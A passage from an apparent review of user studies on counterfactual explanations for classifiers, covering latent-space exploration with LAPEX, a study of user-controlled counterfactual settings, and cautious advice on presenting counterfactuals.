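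One explanation from Kuhl and colleagues is that people find a counterfactual believable when it resembles what actually happened, which favours the closest one. A close counterfactual also changes less, so it is easier to see which plant made the difference. The finding may not carry over to settings where people know the subject, because nobody has expectations about alien diets, whereas a doctor would notice an impossible X-ray. In images, the closest counterfactual is also often an adversarial change too small to see, so people could learn nothing from it. The game measured learning, and players were not asked to trust or follow a model's decisions.

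### Letting users explore

A designer can let users explore a classifier's predictions instead of choosing one counterfactual for them. Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues built LAPEX, which shows a VAE's latent space as a map (*From Embeddings to Exploration*, 2026). Users can pick any point, including one between real examples, and see the decoded image with the classifier's prediction. Sixteen computer scientists used both LAPEX and an ordinary static map of the data, on pictures of digits and clothes.

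Participants scored 90% with LAPEX and 63% with the static map when asked how an image would have to change to be assigned to another class. The difference was statistically significant, but Vanbrabant and colleagues note that the study was too small to measure an effect of this size reliably. Scores for finding the boundary between two classes did not differ significantly.

In another task, participants ranked three regions of the map by how far they would trust the classifier there. One region contained a single, clear class, one contained overlapping classes, and one contained no data. With LAPEX, nine of the 16 participants moved the empty region up their ranking. Five trusted it more than the overlapping region, and the other four trusted it more than the region with a single clear class. The decoder had filled the empty region with clean images, which the classifier labelled confidently,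 and participants took that as evidence that they could trust the classifier there.

This directly measures felt trust, which changed in the wrong direction, at least for those four people. The result is tentative because each person used one dataset with LAPEX and the other with the static map, so differences between the datasets could explain some of the changes. But it is the clearest sign in any of these studies that an autoencoder's realism can itself mislead people.

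Giving users more control did not help them in a laboratory study in Karlsruhe. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, had 64 students of technical subjects spend half an hour working out how a model used five unnamed features. They could generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. One group used fixed settings, a second had the software randomly vary how readily each feature could change, and a third controlled this with sliders.

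| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The students with sliders explored more than those with fixed settings but had the same test scores, and they were the most frustrated. Those with fixed settings felt they understood the model best. Kölmel and colleagues suggest this is an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who see less of a system overestimate how well they understand it. Scores were high in every group, so a harder task might have left more room for the sliders to help. The study did not measure trust or reliance.

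### How to present a counterfactual

None of these studies showed that counterfactuals make people better at rejecting wrong predictions. An organisation that wants this benefit should test for it with its own users. The test needs plenty of wrong predictions, a record of whether people accept or override each one, and a group that sees the prediction without any explanation. Asking people whether they like an explanation cannot replace this test. That is the best-supported advice here, because Hase and Bansal, Kuhl and colleagues, and the Karlsruhe group all found that people's ratings did not reflect what they had learned.

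The evidence for particular ways of presenting counterfactuals is thinner:

- Put real examples next to the counterfactual, with the model's prediction for each. The image grid did as well as counterfactuals overall and better on the background, while counterfactuals were better at revealing colour. Together they might cover each other's gaps, but nobody has tested the combination.
- Mark generated images as generated, and show how close they are to the nearest real example. Vanbrabant and colleagues recommend this after seeing people trust the empty region. The problem appeared among 16 people, and the remedy is untested.
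- Remove changes that do not affect the prediction, or tell users to ignore them. A fifth of the counterfactual users in Sixt and colleagues' study were misled by a faint change in the background. With an autoencoder, it makes sense to start a video from the reconstruction and not from the original image, so that reconstruction errors do not look like part of the explanation.
- Use a close counterfactual to teach someone how a model behaves, provided that the change is visible and makes sense. This rests on one game with an invented subject. When someone has to act on the advice, a plausible counterfactual is still the safer choice.
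- Consider giving ranges instead of exact values for tables. One study supports this, and in it ranges were not significantly better than single values. Since ranges also raised reliance, they suit a model that is more accurate than its users and could do harm with one that is not.
- Start with sensible fixed settings and let users ask for more counterfactuals. Sliders for every feature cost the Karlsruhe students effort and gained them nothing. Kölmel and colleagues also cite an earlier study of loan decisions in which people understood more from several counterfactuals than from one.
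- Ask for the user's own judgement before showing the model's. In a pilot with ten people, Mertes and colleagues noticed that participants often projected their own reasoning onto the classifier, so the main study asked for the two separately. Whether this improves decisions is unknown.
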